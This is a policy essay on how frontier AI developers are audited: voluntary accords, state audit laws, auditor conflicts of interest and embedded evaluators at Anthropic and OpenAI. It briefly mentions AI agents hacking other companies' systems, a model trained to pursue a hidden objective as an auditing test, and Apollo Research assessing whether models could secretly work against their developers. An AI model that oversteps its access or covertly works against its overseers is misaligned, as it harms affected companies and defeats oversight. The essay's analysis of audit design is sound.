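The companies had several reasons to sign the accord. Most already did some of what it describes, so signing required little change. They also signed at a bad time for the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had opened an investigation into several AI companies. An incident at one developer was starting to cause trouble for others, much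 as the Bhopal disaster had for other chemical companies.

Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, reads the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated", Nautilus reports. Firms often police themselves to avoid regulation, as Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. However, the accord doesn't rule out regulation. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

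The government has kept some pressure on the companies. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February, just after the companies' January deadline. Baker Botts adds that the group will consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, so a company that falsely claimed an independent auditor had approved its controls might face a case even though the accord is voluntary.

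### Illinois and compulsory audits

The White House Accord is voluntary, but compliance with the Illinois law, SB 315, is mandatory. Starting in 2028, the law requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits.

The audits rest on other duties, which the Transparency Coalition summarises. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, securing their systems and governing themselves internally. They must put it into practice and update it every year. They must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, and they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets rules on the auditor's access, how long to keep records and publishing the results.

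Since developers have to implement their frameworks, an auditor can check whether a company did what its framework says. But each company writes its own framework, so these audits can also reward vague promises.

SB 315 also makes voluntary promises cheaper to keep, even before anyone has broken the law or paid a penalty. A developer that must pay for an audit in 2028 anyway loses less by hiring an auditor a year early under the White House Accord. Because its rivals face the same legal duty, it has less reason to worry that they will save money by skipping theirs.

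The effect would disappear if the law were no longer in force. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge such a law in court, and Congress could override it. A developer that expected a challenge or an override might put off preparing for the audits.

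### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Rival companies that write rules together must also comply with competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided they also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict companies no more than necessary and leave enough competition.

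Rivals can usually agree on a minimum standard. In 1999, for example, the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. The manufacturers could still compete on price and on efficiency above the minimum.

Competitors can break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. AI developers could run the same legal risk if they agreed not to test more thoroughly than their common standard requires.

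How companies draft a standard also matters. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join an American fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1988. Developers that keep their models' weights private could similarly write a test that every publisher of open-weight models would fail, however safe its models were.

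Safety concerns don't always justify an agreement between competitors to limit competition. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and left it to Congress to decide where competition should be restricted. The ruling is a problem for AI developers who want to slow down together. A common speed limit reduced danger the most in the models of AI races, but a private agreement to limit computing power or delay new AI systems would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

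| What developers agree on | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Common safety tests that any developer can use | Usually lawful if the drafting is open and the tests have a technical basis |
| Sharing reports of accidents and security flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, launch dates and business plans |
| Minimum safeguards that each company may exceed | Usually lawful if the safeguards go no further than safety requires |
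| A promise not to exceed the common safeguards | Probably unlawful |
| A joint pause or a limit on computing power | Very risky without a law or a regulator's order |

Competition law also limits how rivals can punish each other, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical industry's association relied on gentle pressure. If companies must belong to an association to compete, expelling one of them could be an illegal boycott. An independent body with published rules and a right of appeal could punish firms with less legal risk, and supervision by a government agency would reduce that risk further.

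The president's signature on the White House Accord doesn't change this. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't defend price-fixing by saying officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned AI companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts. Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Congress could also grant a limited exemption for safety agreements.

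### Insurance and government contracts

Cheaper insurance is the most obvious benefit that a watchdog could reserve for its members, since INPO's ratings affect the cost of insuring a nuclear plant. But nuclear operators must have insurance to keep their licences, while no American law requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe. A developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can therefore go without the policy.

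Insurers may also prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer might offer cover again to developers with a good audit. This would be easier for common losses, such as those from a chatbot giving customers bad financial advice, because the insurer could use past claims to set a price. It has no past claims from which to estimate how much an audit reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

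Governments could deal with this by copying the nuclear arrangement. They could require frontier developers to carry minimum insurance and to contribute if an accident at any one of them cost more than that developer's policy covered. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to care whether xAI tested its models properly. The careful developers would probably object to paying for the mistakes of the careless ones, but having to pay would also make them demand strict audits.

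Government contracts could also induce firms to join a shared regime. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The government already attaches conditions to what it buys. A July 2025 order bars federal agencies from using AI models with what the administration considers ideological biases. An administration that wanted independent audits could require them in the same way, often without waiting for Congress.

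The threat of losing government contracts has to be credible. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers may decide that a government contract isn't worth the trouble of an audit. The government also wants the best models, so if the only model that could do a job came from a developer that had failed its audit, the department that needed it would be tempted to grant an exception. The requirement would be harder to ignore if officials could grant exceptions only for a fixed period and had to publish their reasons.

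### Developers outside the regime

The inducements work best on American companies that sell access to models on their own servers, and less well on Chinese developers and anyone who publishes a model's weights.

A serious accident with a Chinese model would probably damage American developers' reputations too, but they would have little influence over the company responsible. INPO's members could press one another because they met regularly and answered to the same regulator. Chinese developers answer to their own government. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. An American or European watchdog might achieve more by agreeing with its Chinese counterpart on which tests each would accept than by asking Chinese developers to become members.

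Market access gives a foreign government more leverage. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer with many paying customers in Europe therefore has good reason to comply, but one with hardly any can leave. The EU would also have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no property in Europe, and Illinois would have the same difficulty collecting a penalty.

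US government contracts give Chinese developers almost no incentive, because American agencies are unlikely to buy from them directly. But a government contractor might build a product on a Chinese open-weight model. If the government required an audit of every model in the products it bought, the contractor would have to arrange one or choose a different model. Insurers could set the same requirement for businesses that wanted cover. An auditor could run many safety tests on the published weights without the developer's help, but couldn't check whether the developer followed its own rules or how it had trained the model.

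Open-weight models also make American developers' promises harder to keep. Meta and Nvidia have both published model weights and signed the White House Accord. A signatory is supposed to monitor its models during deployment, but it can't see what someone does with a copy on a private computer. Since nobody can recall published weights, auditors would have to examine a model before publication and assume that some users will remove its safeguards.

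After an open-weight model is published, a government could still regulate the cloud companies that run popular models of this kind for paying customers. It could forbid them to host a model that had failed a safety test or had never been tested. This would reach many businesses that don't want to buy and maintain their own hardware, including those that use Chinese models. It wouldn't stop a criminal group with enough computing power of its own.

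## Appointing, paying and supervising the auditors

Each signatory of the White House Accord will hire its own external auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, as companies already do for financial audits, food-safety inspections and many credit ratings. The model needs no new institution and costs taxpayers nothing, but the auditor's income depends on the firm it is judging.

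### How a client can bend an audit

A company can get a more favourable report without bribing anyone by replacing a strict auditor, since the successor will know why the last one lost the job. Sometimes the company only has to complain. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off its Enron work in March 2001, after Enron complained about him, and Enron went bankrupt nine months later.

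A company can also keep its auditor but narrow the scope of the audit. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. In October 2026 METR proposed a comprehensive method for finding the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers less, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones reported. There may be good reasons to start small, but a reader who sees METR's name on the result could assume that METR did everything it had proposed.

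The company also decides who gets next year's contract, and the auditor knows this even if the company never mentions it. Losing a client would be harder on a frontier AI specialist than on an accounting firm, which can look for another among thousands of listed companies. The specialist might have only three clients and lose a third of its income if one left.

Auditors' concern for their reputations, the usual reply to this objection, is not always enough to keep them honest. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen, which collapsed after Enron, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but that risk didn't deter Andersen. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to drop Enron if keeping it was dangerous. The partners in Houston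 had more reason to keep Enron, because it was one of their office's most important clients.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a different way of hiring auditors for factories in western India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than the measurements alone should have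 cost at most plants, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

The researchers worked with the pollution board and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, they assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.

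Engineering colleges then went back to the plants and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings had matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system, and found that 29% of its audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

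Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found that it reported more truthfully about the plants that hadn't hired it.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. That is a modest change relative to how widely the readings varied. The reductions were concentrated at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

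Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who face checks still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them, and a plant can still bribe an auditor who is well paid from the pool if nobody checks the readings. Better auditing did nothing about plants that filed no audit, roughly a third each year under either system.

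### What carries over to a handful of developers

Gujarat's rules already included much of what people now propose for AI auditors, including certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence. Yet more than a quarter of the audits were false. This is a good reason to doubt that accreditation alone would be enough if developers continue to choose and pay their auditors.

Random assignment would be harder in AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but an AI watchdog might have only four qualified firms to choose from. If two had conflicts of interest, because one sells consulting to the developer and another employs its former head of safety, the developer would have an even chance of guessing its next auditor. A developer could also disqualify an auditor it feared by hiring it for other work. To prevent this, the watchdog could require accredited auditors to get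 permission before accepting other work from a developer.

The threat of exclusion is also weaker in a small market. A watchdog that excluded one of four auditors would lose a quarter of its capacity, so it would be tempted to forgive bad work. It could instead bar the individuals responsible, or stop the audit firm from auditing one subject, such as biological risks, until the firm had hired better staff.

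Repeat checks might work better for AI models than for factories in Gujarat. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model. A second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on that copy with the same tools and settings. It would be harder to repeat an interview with a nervous engineer or a judgment about whether managers take warnings seriously.

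Paying for accuracy is riskier. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to leave out unusual findings, which may be the most valuable ones they produce. The bonus should therefore depend on tests with a known answer. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. A watchdog could occasionally give auditors similar models and pay more to those that found the planted fault.

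### Andersen and the board that inspects auditors

After Enron, Congress left companies paying their auditors and created a body to supervise the auditors instead.

Andersen employees had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. That same month, WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed billions of dollars in false accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a few weeks later. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

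Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen's quality controls and found them satisfactory, and Andersen announced the result a month after Enron's bankruptcy. For auditors of listed companies, the Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, based mainly on their market value.

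Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose audits, often risky ones, and read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They also examine how the firm trains staff, handles conflicts of interest and decides partners' pay. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of the firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

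The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, suspend them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Act originally capped fines on firms at $2 million for an ordinary violation and $15 million for a deliberate, reckless or repeated one. Both limits have since risen with inflation. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record at the time, after hundreds of its staff cheated on internal training tests.

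The Act also made independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and made the partner in charge step aside after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't agree.

So much changed at once that comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of the inspections. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux instead compared foreign auditors with clients listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could inspect and some of whom it couldn't because their governments refused access. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their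 profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once its auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

Inspection seems to help, but it hasn't made audits reliable. In 2023 inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits inspected. The rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors look for risky ones, and an audit with missing evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But auditors had been supervised for 20 years by then, and their profession has settled standards and far more experience than AI auditors have.

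### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors." It would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also propose accreditation with several tiers and specialist endorsements. An auditor might qualify to examine a developer's computer security, for example, but need a partner to assess biological risks.

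Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer couldn't seek out an auditor offering easier ones. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors, which is sensible given what happened in Gujarat.

They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be gentle with it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging old friends or still own shares in the company. In financial auditing, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and used confidential information from them about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on training tests.

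Long cooling-off periods would deprive AI watchdogs of expertise they need, because the people who know how to inspect a frontier developer have often worked at one. If a watchdog banned them for three years, much of their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could start. It could instead let them audit other developers immediately, but ask them to sell their shares and keep them away from their old team's work. When auditors leave to join a developer, the watchdog could have them wait a year and pay part of their salary during that time.

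Established audit firms are enthusiastic about accreditation, which would make them money. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, and she points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't."

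These firms have an interest in the matter, but the Gujarat prices suggest that undercutting is a real problem. Still, rules that reward experience with paperwork would favour them over small research groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues' proposal deserves similar care, since some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might seek accreditation themselves. The watchdog could reduce any one group's advantage by testing applicants on models with planted faults, as well as checking their procedures.

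### California's register

California has gone furthest in putting rules for AI auditors into law. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of purely voluntary promises would probably fall outside the Act.

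Registration is easier than accreditation. An auditor must list its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The register must state that California doesn't endorse the auditors listed. Auditors must assign people who together have the necessary skills, and the agency can adopt stricter professional standards later. The working groups under SB 813, the companion law, could supply some of those standards.

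The conflict rules are more demanding:

- Auditors can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as a conflict by itself.
- They can't evaluate a system that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
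- Anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it.

An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this ban, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer a few days later.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the Act's. This spares them from complying with two sets of rules, but their profession has more experience with company accounts than with AI models.

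Enforcement under the Act looks weak compared with the PCAOB's powers. The agency may investigate when someone reports an auditor, and after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, it can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The Act doesn't provide for routine inspections or set a scale of fines. The auditor delivers its report to the client, who is unlikely to complain if it is too lenient. The most useful complaints may come from the auditor's own staff, whom the Act protects from retaliation. The Act's requirement to keep audit records for ten years would be more useful if the agency's regulations also let it inspect a random sample of them.

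### Accenture and METR

Accenture, a large consulting firm, will supply Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, who will work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends.

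Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic proposed such funding in a policy framework in June. Until it exists, the company plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

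Accenture has ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In December 2025 the companies announced a business group in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train on Anthropic's models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Accenture also helps clients use Claude, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

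On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent." They wrote that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail that condition. Its conflict is similar to the one at Andersen, whose consulting arm broke away in 2000 and became Accenture.

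Accenture does have some advantages. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, and it can hire far more people than a small nonprofit can. It also has a deal with OpenAI to train staff on ChatGPT, and its agreement with Anthropic lets it evaluate other developers, so it doesn't depend on one developer's success. But, as with the Houston partners, the incentives of the people doing the work matter too, and Anthropic's fees may matter much more to the managers at Faculty than to Accenture as a whole. Those managers would be more independent if Accenture based their pay and promotion on the quality of their work rather than on keeping the client.

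METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR would cover its own costs. David Sacks and other critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Straits Times's description of METR's rule covers companies and executives but doesn't mention investors or ordinary employees. METR could answer some of this criticism by publishing the names of its larger donors and their interests in AI companies. Relying on donations also limits how much an evaluator can do, and donors can withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the quality of its audits.

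Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva, 2026). Small nonprofits can't easily audit every frontier developer without a steady income, and the obvious source of that income is the developers.

### Other ways to pay

A developer can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. A watchdog could assign the auditor and make the developer pay a fixed fee, or it could collect a levy from all developers and pay auditors from the pool. In Gujarat, the researchers paid auditors from a pool that they funded themselves. Insurers or the government could also pay.

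| Arrangement | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog assigns the auditor, developer pays a fixed fee | High if the watchdog is independent and the developer can't withhold the fee | Close to today's, plus a small office to run the assignments | Months, if developers agree by contract |
| Compulsory levy on developers | High if someone else decides how to spend it | Developers share the cost, for example by revenue | Slow, because it needs a law |
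| Insurer pays | Good for losses that the insurer covers, poor for larger ones | Developers pay through higher premiums | Slow, because few insurers want the risk |
| Public funding | Free of developers' money but open to political pressure | Taxpayers pay, and must match high salaries | Fast within existing budgets, slow if legislators must approve new money |

Insurers have a strong interest in finding faults that could lead to claims, but only up to the policy limit. If a developer has $500 million of cover and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays no more than it would for a $500 million accident. It therefore has little financial reason to pay for an audit aimed at the worst disasters.

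With public funding, an auditor doesn't depend on developers for money, and the publicly funded UK AI Security Institute already tests models. But governments have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and a minister who wants a national champion to succeed might prefer not to fund a thorough audit of it. A levy on developers avoids annual arguments over the public budget. It should be based on revenue so that a new company doesn't pay as much as Google.

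Paying auditors from a levy and assigning them to companies would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. That system couldn't be ready by the Accord's December deadline, but companies could write better contracts in the meantime. A developer could let its independent directors choose the auditor, sign for three years with no right to cancel over an unwelcome finding, and deposit the fees with a third party in advance. If the auditor resigned or was dismissed anyway, the developer could publish the reason and any disagreements between them within four business days, as American listed companies must.

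Anthropic's pledge averages at least $200 million a year. If Anthropic put some of that money into a pool controlled by an independent board, other developers could contribute before any law required them to. Accenture could still apply for the work, and the board could decide whether the firm's business with Anthropic disqualified it.

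## Giving auditors access and publishing what they find

An auditor with secure funding and no conflicts of interest can still judge only what the company lets it see. METR takes no money from the developers it evaluates, but Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that those developers supply the models it tests and much of the usage it needs to test them. A developer could therefore pressure METR without funding it. A developer could also give auditors full access and then stop them from publishing their findings.

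### What each assurance level can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | What it could conclude |
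|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months testing versions of one system through an online interface, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months, with test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews and the option to remove every safeguard | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's tests with the same results, and the company followed its release procedure |
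| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Constant access for several separately chosen teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

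Suppose a company tells its auditor that the model under test is the one its customers use. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to believe this. At AAL-2, the auditor checks the claim by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not careful fraud.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

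Lower-level audits can be accurate about one system but still misleading about the company as a whole. For example, a developer might control its public chatbot well while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible because auditors would have to know that they had seen everything important. That is very hard to prove when an employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden training runs by accounting for all of a company's computing power, but this is technically difficult. They would also have to keep checking, since a company could change its behaviour as soon as they left.

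Secrecy makes this harder, because the records that would settle a question are often the ones a company most wants to protect. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove mathematically that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data, but this still takes too much computing power for routine use on large models. The software group OpenMined has tested another method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure hardware that lets each side protect its information. Those tests covered only small models that were not in commercial use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

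They also suggest placing auditors inside the company, with about the same access as its employees, as a simpler way to monitor it between formal audits. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this in September 2026.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence." But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

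Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its usual practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

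Neither company fully denied the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI could change what readers learn by redacting reports, even without approving the full text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, but in an audit it matters a lot who decides what is confidential. For example, competitors would want to know how much computing power a company used for safety training, but the public would need to know it too.

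METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October. Reuters reported the next day that METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The evaluators' open letter from September, which by then had more than 200 signatures, also asked for protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost."

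### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

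METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. This gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint could be more embarrassing than the redacted text. But readers still can't tell who is right. An independent arbitrator who could read the full text would be better placed to decide, and Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for such disputes.

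Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish.

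A company can reasonably be cautious with an organisation it hardly knows. But because Anthropic decides which evaluators move up, a new one has an incentive to write a friendly first report. A watchdog could remove that incentive by deciding promotions itself, based on the quality of the evaluator's work and how well it protected confidential information.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the technical design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. Excluding privileged material is normal, but a company could misuse the exclusion by sending awkward safety discussions through its lawyers. METR could ask for a list of the documents withheld as privileged, with their dates, authors and general subjects, as courts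 often require in lawsuits.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs says the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of examiners with decades of established practice, he argues, while six people at a frontier developer would struggle just to read everything they receive. He expects the evaluators to find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and to miss others.

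Krell is probably right about the workload, although a small team can still deter misconduct if the company doesn't know where it will look next. A more important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, while no law yet requires Anthropic to keep the METR team it invited.

METR seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its daily access goes well beyond the interviews and documents of a moderate-assurance audit, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything and would have many subcontractors.

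### OpenAI's four assessments

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. According to ITPro, each assessor gets access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," depending on what its evaluation needs. The resources may include unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with staff.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will examine:

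- Training didn't reward this behaviour.
- Demanding tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

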